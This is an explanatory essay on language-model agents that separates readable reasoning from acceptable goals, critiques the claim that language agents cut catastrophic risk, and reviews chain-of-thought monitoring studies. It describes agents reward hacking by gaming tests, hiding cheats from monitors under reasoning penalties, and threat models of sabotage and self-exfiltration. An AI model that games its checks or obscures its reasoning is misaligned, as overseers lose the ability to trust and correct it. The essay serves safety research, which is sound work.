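# Legible reasoning and aligned goals in language-model agents

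## Language-model agents, their readable reasoning, and their goals

A language agent is a computer program that repeatedly calls a large language model to plan and carry out a task. The model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text until it can continue almost any passage. Because the model takes in and produces text, an agent built around it usually keeps its instructions, its plans and much of its reasoning in ordinary language that people can read. Some authors see this as a safety advantage. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, for example, argue that readable plans make language agents safer than other kinds of AI. How far they are right depends on whether an overseer can read the agent's reasoning and whether the agent's goals are acceptable, two properties that are easily confused.

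### How a language model becomes an agent

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent by five operations organised around a task: perceiving, tracking state, reasoning and deciding, acting, and adapting to feedback. In practice, a fairly simple loop carries out these operations. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A small invented task shows how such a loop runs.

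A shop has a program that computes postage. One of its twelve automatic tests fails because the program returns £31 instead of £26 for a 25-kilogram parcel. The owner types, "Fix the postage calculator so that all the tests pass." The agent program puts this sentence into a prompt, together with standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends the prompt to the model. The model outputs a short plan (find the pricing rule, correct it, run the tests) and a tool call, which is a request to open a file. The agent program opens the file, adds its contents to the prompt, and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a diagnosis, that the code adds the £5 surcharge for heavy parcels twice, and a request to edit the code. The agent program makes the edit, runs the tests, and adds the result to the prompt: all twelve pass. The model's next output is a message to the owner with no tool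 call, so the loop ends.

The word "goal" refers to two things in this story. One is the owner's sentence, which anyone can read. The survey points out that a goal in text like this conditions a particular run and is not an internal component of the agent. The other can't be read off the screen. It is whatever in the network's weights, the many numbers that training adjusts, determines whether the model fills in the plan with steps towards a working calculator or merely towards twelve passes.

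A model's chain of thought is the text it produces as working before it acts or answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, illustrate it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube" and forced the clues to fit. A model with one went through the clues line by line, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain that in the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. They add that this does not guarantee that humans can understand what passes through it.

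### What training by outcomes rewards

Much of these models' skill at long tasks comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each result, and training adjusts the weights to make the text of high-scoring attempts more probable and the text of low-scoring attempts less probable. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at the postage bug and four pass all twelve tests. Three of those four remove the double surcharge. The fourth adds a line that returns 26 whenever the weight is exactly 25 kilograms, and leaves the error in place for every other heavy parcel. All four earn the same reward, so training makes all four approaches more likely. The fourth attempt is an example of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The program does not score the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues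 note that training changes it only through its contribution to a rewarded result, so it may contain things, such as an intent to misbehave, that training discourages in the final output.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable, aligned

Reasoning is *legible* when a human or another model can read and follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades legibility from 0 (gibberish, or a language other than the user's) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). The grade doesn't depend on correctness, so confused reasoning that explores wrong paths can still earn a 4. Five models from 2025 averaged between 97 and just under 100 per cent of the maximum grade on hard exam questions that they had answered correctly.

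Legibility also depends on the reader. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) say that the literature defines the term inconsistently, and they propose testing how well a much weaker model can finish a problem given part of the stronger model's trace. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which had scored 99.7 per cent on the rubric of Emmons and colleagues, ranked eleventh out of twelve on this test. The two results are compatible, since the question sets differ and a rank is relative. But a trace that an educated person can follow may skip steps that a weaker model needs.

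Not every reader sees the same version of a model's reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the raw trace from the provider's summary of it and from the explanation on a user's screen. They warn that each step away from the raw trace can lose hedges and changes of mind, or add coherence that the original lacked. In Bolin's example, the copy of Codex on the user's machine receives the model's reasoning as a short summary and an encrypted block.

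A chain of thought is *faithful* when it reflects the considerations that produced the behaviour. A readable chain of thought can be unfaithful even when the model needs it to reach the right answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult medical diagnoses and compared how often a model reached the right answer with a given fact about the patient in the prompt (p₁) and without it (p₀). The fraction (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ is a lower bound on the share of right answers to which the fact contributed. If the rates are 50 and 40 per cent, for instance, the fact contributed to at least a fifth of the right answers, and the chains of thought should mention its influence at least that often. The bound was 19 per cent for the patient's sex and 24 per cent for one clinical attribute. The chains of thought almost never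 mentioned either influence, even though the model had less than a one per cent chance of getting these cases right without a chain of thought. The method assumes that a fact with a sizeable effect is among the key factors a chain of thought should mention, and it can assess only a batch of chains of thought, not a single one.

A *monitor* is a person or model that reads an agent's reasoning or actions and flags suspected misbehaviour. Bürger and colleagues use Guan and colleagues' definition of *monitorability*, "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The property may concern influence (did the expected value in the test shape the edit?), process (did the agent open the test file?) or outcome (does the edit cheat?). An agent's monitorability can vary with the property and the monitor.

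Li and colleagues show how much depends on the monitor. They asked a jury of three language models to grade another model's analyses of security flaws in code, given the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. The jury's grades exactly matched the human grades in 42 per cent of 59 cases, while answering "correct" every time would have matched 53 per cent. In one case all three jurors accepted an account of a memory error that could not occur. Two humans who graded the same analyses agreed with each other much better than the jury agreed with either (a kappa, or chance-corrected agreement, of 0.56 against about 0.15), so the mismatch was at least partly due to the jury rather than the text.

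An agent is *aligned*, or has acceptable goals, when its dispositions lead it to act in ways its overseers could endorse, even in situations nobody has tested yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names two common failures. In goal misspecification, the stated objective is an imperfect proxy for what the developer wants, as when passing twelve tests stands in for calculating postage correctly. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits its training data but generalises wrongly to new cases. For example, an agent that has learned only to make tests pass might repair code properly throughout training because the tests there are thorough, then begin to cheat when it meets a thin set of tests. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, says only that the developer "hopes" the values a model has generalised from its training examples match the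 ones the developer had in mind.

An agent's reasoning can be legible, faithful and monitorable even when its goals are unacceptable. Suppose the postage agent's chain of thought reads, "The failing test checks only 25 kg. I will return 26 for that weight and leave the rest," and the agent then makes exactly that edit. The reasoning is legible, it is faithful because the stated consideration produced the edit, and it is monitorable because any competent monitor will predict the cheat. But the agent's goals are not acceptable, since the shop goes on overcharging every other customer with a heavy parcel. Acceptable goals don't entail legible reasoning either, since an agent could fix the surcharge honestly while reasoning in fragments that no one can follow.

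### The same agent in four situations

The two properties, readable reasoning and acceptable goals, combine in four ways.

| | What the coding agent does | What the overseer sees | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning, acceptable goals | Removes the double surcharge | A plan to correct the surcharge, and an edit that matches it | Find out whether the text reflects what drove the edit, and whether the agent acts as well on other tasks |
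| Readable reasoning, bad goals | Returns 26 pounds for 25 kg and nothing else | A plan to satisfy the test and leave the error | Block the edit, then change the agent so that it stops cheating |
| Unreadable reasoning, acceptable goals | Removes the double surcharge | Fragments without evident meaning, and a sound edit | Establish from the code and further tests that the edit is sound |
| Unreadable reasoning, bad goals | Returns 26 pounds for 25 kg and nothing else | Fragments without evident meaning, and twelve passes | Discover the cheat from the code alone, block it, and change the agent without a stated reason to work from |

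A readable plan is valuable when an agent has bad goals, because the overseer can read about the cheat in a sentence. If the plan is unreadable, the overseer has to search the code for it. That search is a minor nuisance in a postage calculator, but OpenAI calls it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code by hand.

The table, however, describes an agent whose goals are already known, and an overseer does not know them. An honest agent produces a trace about correcting the surcharge, but an agent with bad goals may produce the same trace if the reasoning behind the cheat does not appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues write that a model "can be misaligned without visible malign reasoning".

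The fact that an overseer can see what an agent is planning does not imply that the plan is acceptable. Seeing the plan gives the overseer better evidence about the agent, but that evidence may show that the plan is acceptable or that it is not, and it does not change the plan in either case.

### Read, detect, respond, repair

Readable text can still lead to safety, but only through four steps, and each step can fail even when the one before it succeeds.

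To *read* an agent's reasoning is to have it in a form that the overseer can follow. To *detect* misbehaviour is to identify it in that reasoning, ideally before the agent acts, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The brief recommends such monitoring as one of several layers of defence. Measured detection rates vary with the task and the monitor. To *respond* is to act on the instance detected, and Korbak and colleagues list blocking the flagged output, replacing it with a safer action and reviewing it in more depth. Responding requires mechanisms beyond readable reasoning, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists legibility separately from runtime assurance, interruptibility and human oversight among its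 ten principles for managing agents.

To *repair* is to apply a *remedy*, a change that removes the cause of the misbehaviour. This is a separate step from detecting and blocking it. Suppose an agent sets out to cheat in 100 of 1,000 runs. The plan appears in its chain of thought in 80 of those runs, a monitor flags 72 of the 80, and the overseer blocks every flagged edit. This greatly reduces the number of cheats that get through, from 100 to 28. But in the next 1,000 runs the agent sets out to cheat another 100 times, because monitoring and blocking haven't changed its weights.

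One way to fix the postage agent might be to improve the tests, so that returning 26 for a single weight no longer earns a reward, and then train the agent further. A more direct method is a *penalty on reasoning*, a training signal that lowers the reward whenever the chain of thought contains something unwanted, such as a plan to satisfy only the test. Korbak and colleagues find it plausible, though far from clear, that some training of the reasoning itself could substantially improve alignment. They also warn that such training may make the chain of thought a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. An agent can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it in the chain of thought. The second outcome is called *obfuscation*, and an overseer who reads only the chain of thought cannot distinguish it from the first.

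## The argument that readable plans make language agents safer

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), argue that language agents make it much less likely that people will lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI they mean an agent that can make complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals and carry them out effectively. They call it a "misalignment catastrophe" if people lose control of such a system and the result is existential for humanity, such as extinction. They set aside catastrophes that people cause on purpose. They call a system "fully aligned" if it has an acceptably low probability of seeking power. This is a weaker standard than having acceptable goals, since a postage agent that cheats on its tests but seeks no power would meet it.

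### The premises

The argument starts from a design in which a language model does most of the cognitive work, and one or more files hold sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, goals, plans and observations. The main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. A written backstory gives each resident an occupation, relationships and goals. A program records what the resident observes in a "memory stream" and uses the model, a version of GPT-3.5, to score the memories for importance and pick out the relevant ones. It also uses the model to generalise about the resident's values and relationships, and adds these generalisations to the stream. Each day the model writes a plan from this material, and the resident acts on the plan and revises it as events require. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening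 the whole town was talking about his chances.

With this design in view, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People give a language agent its goal in ordinary language.
2. The agent keeps its goals, beliefs, observations and plans as sentences that people can read.
3. The program around the model fixes the role of each sentence, so that a sentence stored as a goal steers planning and a sentence stored as a plan steers action.
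4. The model has enough common sense to understand the goal as its author meant it, including in unfamiliar situations.
5. Language agents therefore suffer less from reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, and people can interpret them more easily.
6. Builders of AGI will probably choose this design.
7. So a misalignment catastrophe, given AGI, is much less likely than it seemed before language agents existed.

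None of this requires that an agent really believes or wants anything. It only has to behave as though it does.

Reward misspecification is a problem for anyone who has to write a goal as a formula. Popov and colleagues (2017) tried to train an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent needs no such formula, because its user can ask in English for the red bricks to go on top of the blue ones, and a model like GPT-4 can tell that flipping a brick is a bad plan for stacking it.

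Several of their examples of goal misgeneralisation come from Langosco and colleagues (2022), who trained an agent to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. In a new setting with many keys and few chests, the agent turned out to have two goals, collecting keys and opening chests. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When later given a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it tended to choose the gem, because its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered. A user can tell a language agent which of the two matters, or that keys are useful only for opening chests.

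Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents are easier to interpret because people can read what an agent is trying to do and how it plans to do it. They contrast this with Gato, a single network that Reed and colleagues (2022) trained to handle text, images and games. Gato keeps nothing that resembles a belief or a desire, and it can be hard to say why it performs a given action. They acknowledge that people can read a language agent's sentences but can't interpret many of the processes in the model that produce them. They compare this to how we explain a person's actions by her reasons, even though we can't read those reasons off her neurons.

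The argument depends heavily on its premise about common sense. Knowing what a goal means is different from being disposed to pursue it, and the paper's own list of failures includes an example. InstructGPT understood English well, and its developers trained it to give helpful answers to harmless questions, but it also explained how to steal without getting caught.

### The figures

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the danger into a chain of claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the four claims that come after the arrival of AGI. They think language agents make it "very substantially" less probable that AGI that doesn't seek power is much harder to build than AGI that does, and that power-seeking, once it starts, disempowers humanity. They also think language agents "moderately" reduce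 the probability that some system encounters an input that causes it to seek power.

They try two numerical readings of these words. In the stronger reading, a "very substantial" reduction is tenfold and a "moderate" one is a half. In the milder reading, they are a half and a quarter, respectively.

| Claim, given AGI and the claims above it | Carlsmith | Stronger reading | Milder reading |
|---|---|---|---|
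| AGI that doesn't seek power is much harder to build than AGI that may | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four (the product) | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

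The authors offer these calculations for concreteness and say they find precise probabilities difficult to assign. That caution is warranted, because the numbers are translations of adjectives, and the choice of translation changes the answer almost fortyfold. The stronger reading gives a 200-fold reduction and the milder one about a fivefold reduction. The paper's introduction gives a figure between the two, a reduction of about one order of magnitude.

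The totals also combine two quite different benefits. Stating goals in English is supposed to lower the probabilities in the first two rows of the table. Reading the agent's plans is supposed to lower the probability in the third, because it makes power-seeking agents easier to "detect and disable". The authors give only combined totals, but some further arithmetic on their figures, which is not their own, separates the two. On the stronger reading:

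- Stating goals in English, with no gain from detection: 0.04 × 0.325 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 0.5 per cent.
- Detecting and disabling, with no gain from written goals: 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.04 × 0.95, or about 1 per cent.

On the milder reading, the results are about 3.7 and 4.9 per cent. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the claim that written goals determine what an agent pursues. Someone who accepts only that the plans are readable can get from 10 per cent to 1 per cent at best, and only if detection works as well as it does on the stronger reading.

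### What "detect and disable" requires

Detecting a plan and disabling the agent are separate achievements, and it helps to give each its own probability. (The formula that follows is also an addition to the paper.) Let *d* be the chance that an overseer reads the plan in time, and *a* the chance that reading it leads to an effective stop. The third probability in the table then becomes

0.4 × (1 − *d* × *a*).

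The 0.4 presumably already allows for whatever resistance people would put up without readable plans, so *d* and *a* measure what the plans add. Reducing 0.4 to 0.04 requires *d* × *a* to be 0.9, so each must be at least 0.9, or about 0.95 if they are equal. If overseers instead read four plans in five in time (*d* = 0.8) and half of those readings lead to an effective stop (*a* = 0.5), the third probability falls only to 0.24. With the other factors unchanged, the total is 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.24 × 0.95, or about 5.9 per cent, which is a real improvement on 10 per cent but far from a tenfold one.

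Four steps lead from readable text to safety. The factor *d* covers two of them, reading and detection, and *a* covers a third, the response. A failure at any of these three steps lowers the product.

The formula also treats the danger as a single episode, whereas Carlsmith's claims concern multiple AGI systems. If ten agents independently seek power, and one getting past overseers is enough to leave the 0.4 unchanged, overseers need about a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all ten. Assuming independence may be too pessimistic, because catching one agent could alert overseers to the other nine, particularly if all ten run on the same model.

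Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose safeguards that would raise both numbers. A model such as GPT-4 could grade every plan for effectiveness and danger. If a plan failed, the program could automatically stop the agent from acting on it while people investigated the model. Another safeguard would let the agent act only when, say, ten instances of the model recommend the same plan. Automatic blocking would raise *a* considerably. Agreement among ten instances is weaker evidence than it sounds, because copies of one network are likely to share its faults.

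One of their thought experiments shows that an agent can be readable without being safe. They imagine a language agent in charge of a mining submersible on the seabed, too isolated to communicate with its human overseers, which discovers an intelligent form of life that its mining harms. They concede a real danger that it would keep mining, but add that a human might too. They think it would probably still behave interpretably, because it would go on producing means-end reasoning in words. But nobody is there to read those words, so *d* in the formula is zero for human overseers, however clearly the agent writes. Any protection has to come from the proposed automatic oversight built into the agent.

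### Objections and replies

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that the model inside an agent might develop its own goals and secretly pursue them. For example, a future "GPT-10" asked to organise a Valentine's Day party might write a plan that secretly serves those goals. They think this would be very difficult. Nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, so it has no incentive to mislead and doesn't know how its answers would affect the agent's actions. And since running the agent doesn't change the model's weights, a long-term plan could persist only as text in the agent's memory, where it would not be secret.

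Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted a draft on two online forums, where commenters challenged both of these assumptions. One commenter pointed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model's weights according to how people rate its behaviour. The commenter argued that because the ratings cover fairly long stretches of behaviour, this training in effect gives the model the information that it is the foundation of an agent. The training could also teach the model policies that generalise badly, which would bring back goal misgeneralisation.

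Kirk-Giannini replied that whether a model is an agent is a separate question from whether it is aware that it is running one. A model like GPT-4 answers prompts from hundreds of thousands of users and retains nothing between them. Occasionally it gets a prompt about how someone with certain beliefs and desires would act. To exploit the agent behind that prompt, the model would have to work out that the agent exists and can act in the world, form a plan for manipulating it, and store the plan where the model could find it again but outside observers could not.

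Another commenter thought that a capable model could meet these demanding conditions. The model could recognize from the prompt that it was part of an agent, because the prompt would be long, would contain text much like the model's own, and might list the ideas the model would have tried first, with reasons why each had failed. The model also would not need to store its plan. If a certain context leads it to a certain plan, it only has to make the next context similar enough to lead to that plan again. The commenter granted that a model that had not been trained as an agent and whose weights stayed fixed could probably store information only where people could see it.

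The dispute then turned to which systems the argument covers. The first commenter predicted that developers would train special models for agentic work. Kirk-Giannini answered that a model trained that way and left to operate in the world is quite different from a language agent in his sense, which by definition has memory in natural language. He allowed that some ways of setting up a language agent might be no safer than ordinary reinforcement learning, but said it was enough that safer ways exist.

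That defends the claim about the design but weakens the claim about risk. The revised probabilities partly reflect a judgement that language agents will be widely used, for which the paper gives three reasons: they are more capable and easier to use, buyers prefer systems they can understand, and the safety benefits will attract investment. The commenter was not convinced. To see how much confidence the revised figures require, suppose that language agents carried no risk and that every other design kept Carlsmith's 10 per cent. The overall risk could then fall to 0.05 per cent only if the chance of AGI taking some other form were at most 0.5 per cent. For the milder figure of 1.9 per cent, that chance could be as high as about 19 per cent.

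Another objection was that an agent's stored text may not mean what it appears to mean. One commenter imagined altering BabyAGI, an early language agent, to store the opposite of every task and reverse it again on retrieval. Its files would be in plain English but mean the opposite of what they say. Defenders of the argument replied that they had never claimed every agent's sentences have their ordinary meanings, and that someone who studies a particular agent's architecture can work out what its stored sentences do. This answers the BabyAGI case well, because a programmer wrote the reversal and another programmer can find it. It would not help if the change in meaning had arisen inside the neural network, where there is no such code to inspect.

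Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for an answer because a hint in the prompt favoured it, without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond that language agents would not receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 did not make the same errors when they tried similar prompts on it. Their response looks weaker now, because the ordinary clinical details that Bürger and colleagues supplied about patients influenced diagnoses without appearing in the reasoning. An agent's prompt also accumulates files and messages from other people, some of whom will have opinions about the answer.

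Yum (2024) accepts that language agents are easier to align but argues that this makes them less safe, because a system that is easier to control is also easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agrees that misuse is a serious danger and that there may be difficult trade-offs, but objects that Yum has not compared a world that adopts language agents with one that doesn't. He argues that many of the harms Yum lists, such as wider surveillance, depend on advances that are foreseeable with or without language agents, and that Yum leaves out the misalignment catastrophe that language agents are supposed to prevent. This objection is fair, but it doesn't establish how much misuse easier alignment would add. The claimed fall from 10 per cent to 0.05 per cent therefore applies to only one kind of catastrophe, and the total risk from AI could fall by much less.

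### The assumptions and the agents of 2025 and 2026

Both assumptions about the model fit Smallville reasonably well, but they fit current coding agents much less well. In the Codex loop that Bolin described in 2026, the prompt lists the tools that the model can call, so the model doesn't have to infer from subtle clues that its outputs drive an agent. This removes one of the obstacles on Kirk-Giannini's list, but it doesn't give the model a motive, since a model can have complete information about the loop and still do what the user asked.

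The assumption about memory is partly right. Running the Codex loop changes the prompt but not the weights. But the loop also carries the model's full reasoning, which reaches the user's machine only in encrypted form, so the user can't read it. A coding agent can also write to the user's files and open them again later. A person could read a note it left there, but finding it would mean searching through perhaps thousands of lines of code.

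Training before the run matters more, because whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning stays in its weights from one run to the next. A model that has learned to satisfy weak tests can cheat in run after run without written instructions from an earlier run. Training also brings back the problem of reward misspecification. The shop owner's English instruction was clear and the model could understand it, but training had rewarded the cheat as highly as the honest repairs.

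Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had suggested that developers instead keep a model with roughly GPT-4's reasoning ability and improve the agent's memory and tools. They wrote that language agents might struggle with tasks that call for know-how or experimentation, and that developers would then have an incentive to invest in reinforcement learning. As a compromise, they proposed adding modules that learn narrow skills by reinforcement. But developers have applied reinforcement learning to the language model itself, so the paper's contrast between language agents and reinforcement-learning agents no longer divides the leading systems into two groups.

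A parallel online debate about the same kind of agent was about this point. One participant expected developers to train agents end to end on complicated tasks, and expected chains of thought to become less faithful as models improved. Another thought that such training would add little to performance, and that agents would continue to reason in steps that people could at least superficially understand. The first forecast has held up better on training, but the second has held up better on how the text reads, since the five models that Emmons and colleagues graded in 2025 wrote almost perfectly legible reasoning.

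### Language agents against agents without readable plans

The argument holds up best when it compares language agents with agents that keep no readable plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a much less safe future in which sophisticated descendants of Gato manipulate physical objects without specifying their plans in words. For such an agent, *d* is close to zero because there is no plan to read. With a language agent for which *d* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.5, the total falls from about 10 per cent to 5.9 per cent. Even with much lower values of *d* and *a*, the language agent would still be safer, other things being equal.

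Other things may not be equal, because readable plans could make overseers complacent enough to drop checks they would have kept for an opaque system. If that raised the chance of unchecked power-seeking from 0.4 to 0.67 before anyone read a plan, the whole gain at *d* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.5 would disappear. The comparison therefore favours language agents only if reading plans adds to other safeguards rather than replacing them.

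A narrower version of the claim about written goals holds. English works far better than a reward formula for telling a trained agent what to do, and a user can add constraints, such as an instruction not to harm humans, without retraining the agent. This makes it easier to give the agent the right instruction, but it gives much less assurance about the dispositions the agent will have when carrying it out.

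The authors' recommendation is more modest than their figures. They allow that not building agents at all may be safer, and recommend language agents to those who will invest in agents anyway. In the forum discussion, Kirk-Giannini denied that the paper offers any guarantee of safety, and the authors' side agreed that its claims about such a new technology need empirical verification. Korbak and colleagues have since made a more cautious case for readable reasoning, and experimenters have begun to measure how often a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning catches misbehaviour. That rate is a large part of what *d* stands for.

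## What a monitor catches by reading the chain of thought

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can detect a plan only if the agent writes something about it. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. Models need to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, and they tend to do so on easier ones too. Experimenters have since found that monitors catch a great deal of misbehaviour this way, although the monitors do best when the agent had no incentive to hide it.

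### The need and the tendency to think out loud

A Transformer has to write down intermediate results on long problems because of the way it computes. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can draw on what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but what is computed near the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only through the token that the model writes and then reads. Suppose a network has 60 layers, each able to do one step of a problem, and the problem takes 200 steps that each depend on the one before. The network can't finish in a single pass, so it has to write down intermediate results and continue from them.

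Korbak and colleagues expect a model's chain of thought to be readable by default, because models learn from human writing to use words much as people do. They also think it likely that many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights to an outside server, require difficult reasoning, because they involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. If they are right, a model would have to write out some of its reasoning to plan such harms.

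The postage cheat is different because returning 26 for one weight takes so little thought that a capable model could probably do it without writing out any reasoning. A monitor that catches this cheat relies on the model's tendency to write out its plans. Models often do so, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that both reasons have limits. Even on a hard task, the text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. Some dangerous actions take little reasoning, and there will be more of them as people trust agents with higher stakes. An agent with access to a company's payroll, for instance, could do a lot of damage with one command. More capable models may also do more of their reasoning internally, which would leave fewer tasks that require text. Nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far depends on models needing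 to reason in text and how much on their tendency to do so. The difference matters because a model that realises it is being monitored might suppress the tendency. It could not so easily escape the need, though Korbak and colleagues warn that it might learn to disguise the reasoning it needs.

### A weaker model catches a stronger one cheating

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes monitoring OpenAI's most capable reasoning model at the time, during its training. The model had to add features to a codebase so that all the automatic tests passed. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model, with a simple instruction to look for signs that the model was cheating or skipping the tests.

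Two cheats spread to nearly every training environment. In one, the agent exploited a bug that let it end the program before all the tests had run. In the other, it raised an error that made the testing program skip its checks. Both leave a recognisable string in the code, so the researchers could find them with a text search and use the results as an answer key. They compared a monitor that saw only the agent's actions and final outputs with one that also saw its chain of thought. In the table, recall is the share of cheats that the monitor flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that matched the answer key.

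| What the monitor saw | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both cheats | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

When the monitor could read the reasoning, the share of cheats it missed fell from 40 per cent to 5 per cent, and its precision fell by four points. The real drop in precision may be smaller, because the monitor was looking for any misbehaviour and some of the flags counted as wrong may have caught other cheats.

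The 95 per cent figure is for a monitor that read both the agent's reasoning and its actions. In a further experiment with a less advanced agent, the monitor read only the chain of thought. Its recall rose to nearly 100 per cent as the agent learned to rewrite the tests instead of the code. This happened with the same monitor, because the agent wrote more openly about cheating.

Baker and colleagues suggest that a model writes down its plan to cheat because doing so makes the cheat more likely. Once the model has written "This seems hard, let me try to skip some of the unit tests", code that skips the tests is a more probable continuation than an honest solution. Training that rewards the cheat can therefore reinforce the sentence as well.

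The monitor also caught rarer cheats that worked only on particular problems. The agent wrote placeholders where the tests checked little, decompiled a leftover file that contained the reference solution, and read the expected values out of the test files. In one case it noted that the tests checked only one function, and made that function always return "true". The monitor's recall on these cheats is unknown because nobody had a complete list of them. The researchers say they found few that the monitor had missed, but they call this anecdotal, and their count leaves out any cheats that both they and the monitor missed.

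The recall figure therefore applies to two crude cheats that the agent gained nothing by hiding. When the same researchers penalised incriminating reasoning, a model learned to cheat without mentioning it. The recall figure was still a striking early result, because it showed that a weak model with a short instruction could oversee a much stronger one.

### Measuring monitorability across many tasks

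Two cheats in one training run are a narrow basis for conclusions about other behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents a much broader study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, in which Guan and colleagues assembled 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. The evaluations are of three kinds:

- An intervention evaluation changes something in the agent's situation, for example by adding a hint to the prompt. The monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the change influenced the answer.
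- A process evaluation uses a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a piece of mathematics that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the one the agent took.
- An outcome-property evaluation asks the monitor to predict something checkable in the agent's output, such as whether its code cheats.

An intervention such as a hint doesn't affect every answer, so evaluators need to find the prompts where it does. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the same method to another model, describes sampling 30 responses to each prompt with the intervention and 30 without it. Evaluators then keep the prompts where the intervention made a difference and score them on separate responses, because reusing the first set would favour prompts where chance had exaggerated the effect.

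The score, called g-mean², is the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. A monitor that flags 90 per cent of the cheats and clears 80 per cent of the honest runs scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run catches every cheat but scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags runs by coin flip scores 0.25.

The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, so it works well for comparing agents, but an overseer can't use it alone to judge how far to trust a flag. Suppose an agent cheats in 10 of 10,000 runs and a monitor correctly classifies 95 per cent of both cheating and honest runs, for a score of about 0.90. It will flag nine or ten cheating runs and about 500 honest ones, so only about one flag in fifty will be correct. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where having the model try again takes little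 time or compute.

In almost every setting, a monitor that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and outputs. OpenAI describes most frontier reasoning models as fairly monitorable, with exceptions. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether reasoning about pleasing the user is visible.

### Longer reasoning, more training and larger models

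Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. This fits the working-memory argument, although longer reasoning also gives the monitor more to read.

In the two frontier training runs that OpenAI examined, monitorability rose in the early steps of reinforcement learning and then changed little. OpenAI had reason to fear that it would fall. Limits on length encourage a model to reason less, the model may earn reward more easily by avoiding lines of reasoning that sometimes end badly, and its way of writing may drift at random. OpenAI notes that it has only two data points and that much larger runs could have a different effect.

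A larger network does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its reasoning can take place where no monitor can read it. To test this, the researchers trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, gave them the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding, and compared them at equal levels of capability. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Developers could therefore improve monitorability by running a smaller model for longer and accepting a small loss of capability, a trade-off that OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once and the medium-sized one was well off the trend.

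Larger models were generally better monitors, and reasoning models monitored better when they reasoned for longer. With o4-mini as the agent, monitoring improved faster with additional reasoning when the monitor could see the agent's chain of thought.

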